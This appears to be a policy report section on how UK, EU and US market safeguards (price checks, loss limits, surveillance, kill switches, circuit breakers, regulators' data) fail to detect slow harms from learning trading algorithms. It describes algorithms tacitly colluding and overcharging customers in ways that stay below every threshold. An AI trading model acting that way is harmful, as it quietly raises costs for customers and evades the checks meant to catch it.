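Pre-trade checks stop large pricing mistakes, but the added costs from weak competition are far too small to trigger them. Suppose collusion raises a trading cost of 3 basis points by 10%, or 0.3 basis points. A check that blocks orders more than 5% from the market price allows errors of up to 500 basis points, over 1,600 times as much. A check tight enough to catch the overcharge would also block ordinary trades, because prices constantly move by more than 0.3 basis points.

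Position and loss limits mostly protect the firm that sets them. In the EU, a firm's monitoring has to raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. But a program that overcharges the firm's customers makes money, so it never reaches a loss limit. Limits on each firm's position also don't cap the total held across firms. If 100 firms each hold $500 million of the same shares, each may be well below its own limit, but together they would have $50 billion to sell.

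EU firms must test that a program behaves as intended and doesn't contribute to disorderly trading. They must also check once a year that their systems can handle twice the busiest message traffic of the previous six months. These tests are good at finding faults like Knight's but less useful for a program that changes through learning, as the investors in the fund-withdrawal study did late in their training. A firm also can't test its program against its rivals' programs, because it doesn't have them.

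Surveillance software at an EU firm has to flag possible manipulation no later than the next trading day. It works best on known patterns, such as spoofing. In a bubble like the one in Dou's simulations, each firm would see only its own genuine purchases after good news.

A kill switch works within seconds, but Knight's staff took about 45 minutes to stop their faulty orders because they didn't know what was causing them. When one firm stops trading, everyone else also has fewer buyers and sellers to trade with, as happened in the flash crash. The market-wide switch that Breeden mentioned would avoid this by stopping everybody at once. Somebody would still have to recognise a meltdown before using it, and a slow rise in trading costs would never look like one.

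Circuit breakers react to the size of a price move within a set time. US exchanges pause all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20% they close for the day. For single shares, exchanges compare the price with its average over the previous five minutes. If a large company's share price moves more than about 5% from that average and doesn't return within 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes. European exchanges must also be able to halt trading after a sharp move, but they choose their own thresholds.

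Because the comparison starts again each day, an index that fell 1% a day would never trigger the market-wide pause, even though it would lose 45% of its value in 60 trading days, or about three months. This design is reasonable because a pause gives people time to correct a mistake or find new buyers, and shouldn't prevent prices from falling for good reasons. But a circuit breaker is triggered by the size of a fall, regardless of whether there are good reasons for it.

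### Who watches for slow damage

Apart from the yearly reviews, all of these controls act within about a day, and only circuit breakers apply to many firms at once. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee comes closest to watching the whole market over months and years. In 2025 it listed its sources of information on AI in markets as the AI survey, conversations with firms and supervisors, outside research, and market data such as volatility and firms' positions.

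Data on positions could reveal crowding or a build-up of borrowing before a crash. Volatility is a weaker signal, since it barely rose in Kohli's simulation even when automated accounts held 15% of the market. The list includes neither trading costs nor how accurately prices reflect what companies are worth, the measures that collusion would affect.

The FCA is extending its reporting rules to serious AI failures and near-misses. This should help it learn from accidents, but firms can report only the accidents they notice, and a spread that is slightly too wide doesn't look like one. The regulator is also building an AI agent to help supervise about 9,000 small firms that report their trades, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). The agent could in principle compare firms over long periods if the FCA designed it to.

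Much of the data needed to repeat the German petrol study in financial markets already exists. In the UK and the EU, firms must include in their trade reports a code for any algorithm that made the investment decision or carried out the trade. The code doesn't show whether the algorithm learns or when it started to, but a regulator could do the study if firms also had to report those two facts.

The FCA can also study a market under the Enterprise Act 2002, one of the laws that Rathi said the FCA would use to the full, and refer that market to the UK's competition authority for an investigation. The authority then asks whether some feature of the market harms competition, and it doesn't have to prove an agreement or intent. This power therefore suits tacit collusion between programs better than the laws against price fixing do. But an investigation can take well over a year, and the FCA needs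 reasonable grounds to suspect a problem before it can refer a market.

A UK regulator's request for data has revealed this kind of damage before. Aquilina and colleagues used the London message records it produced to estimate the cost of the race for speed, but those records covered only 43 trading days.
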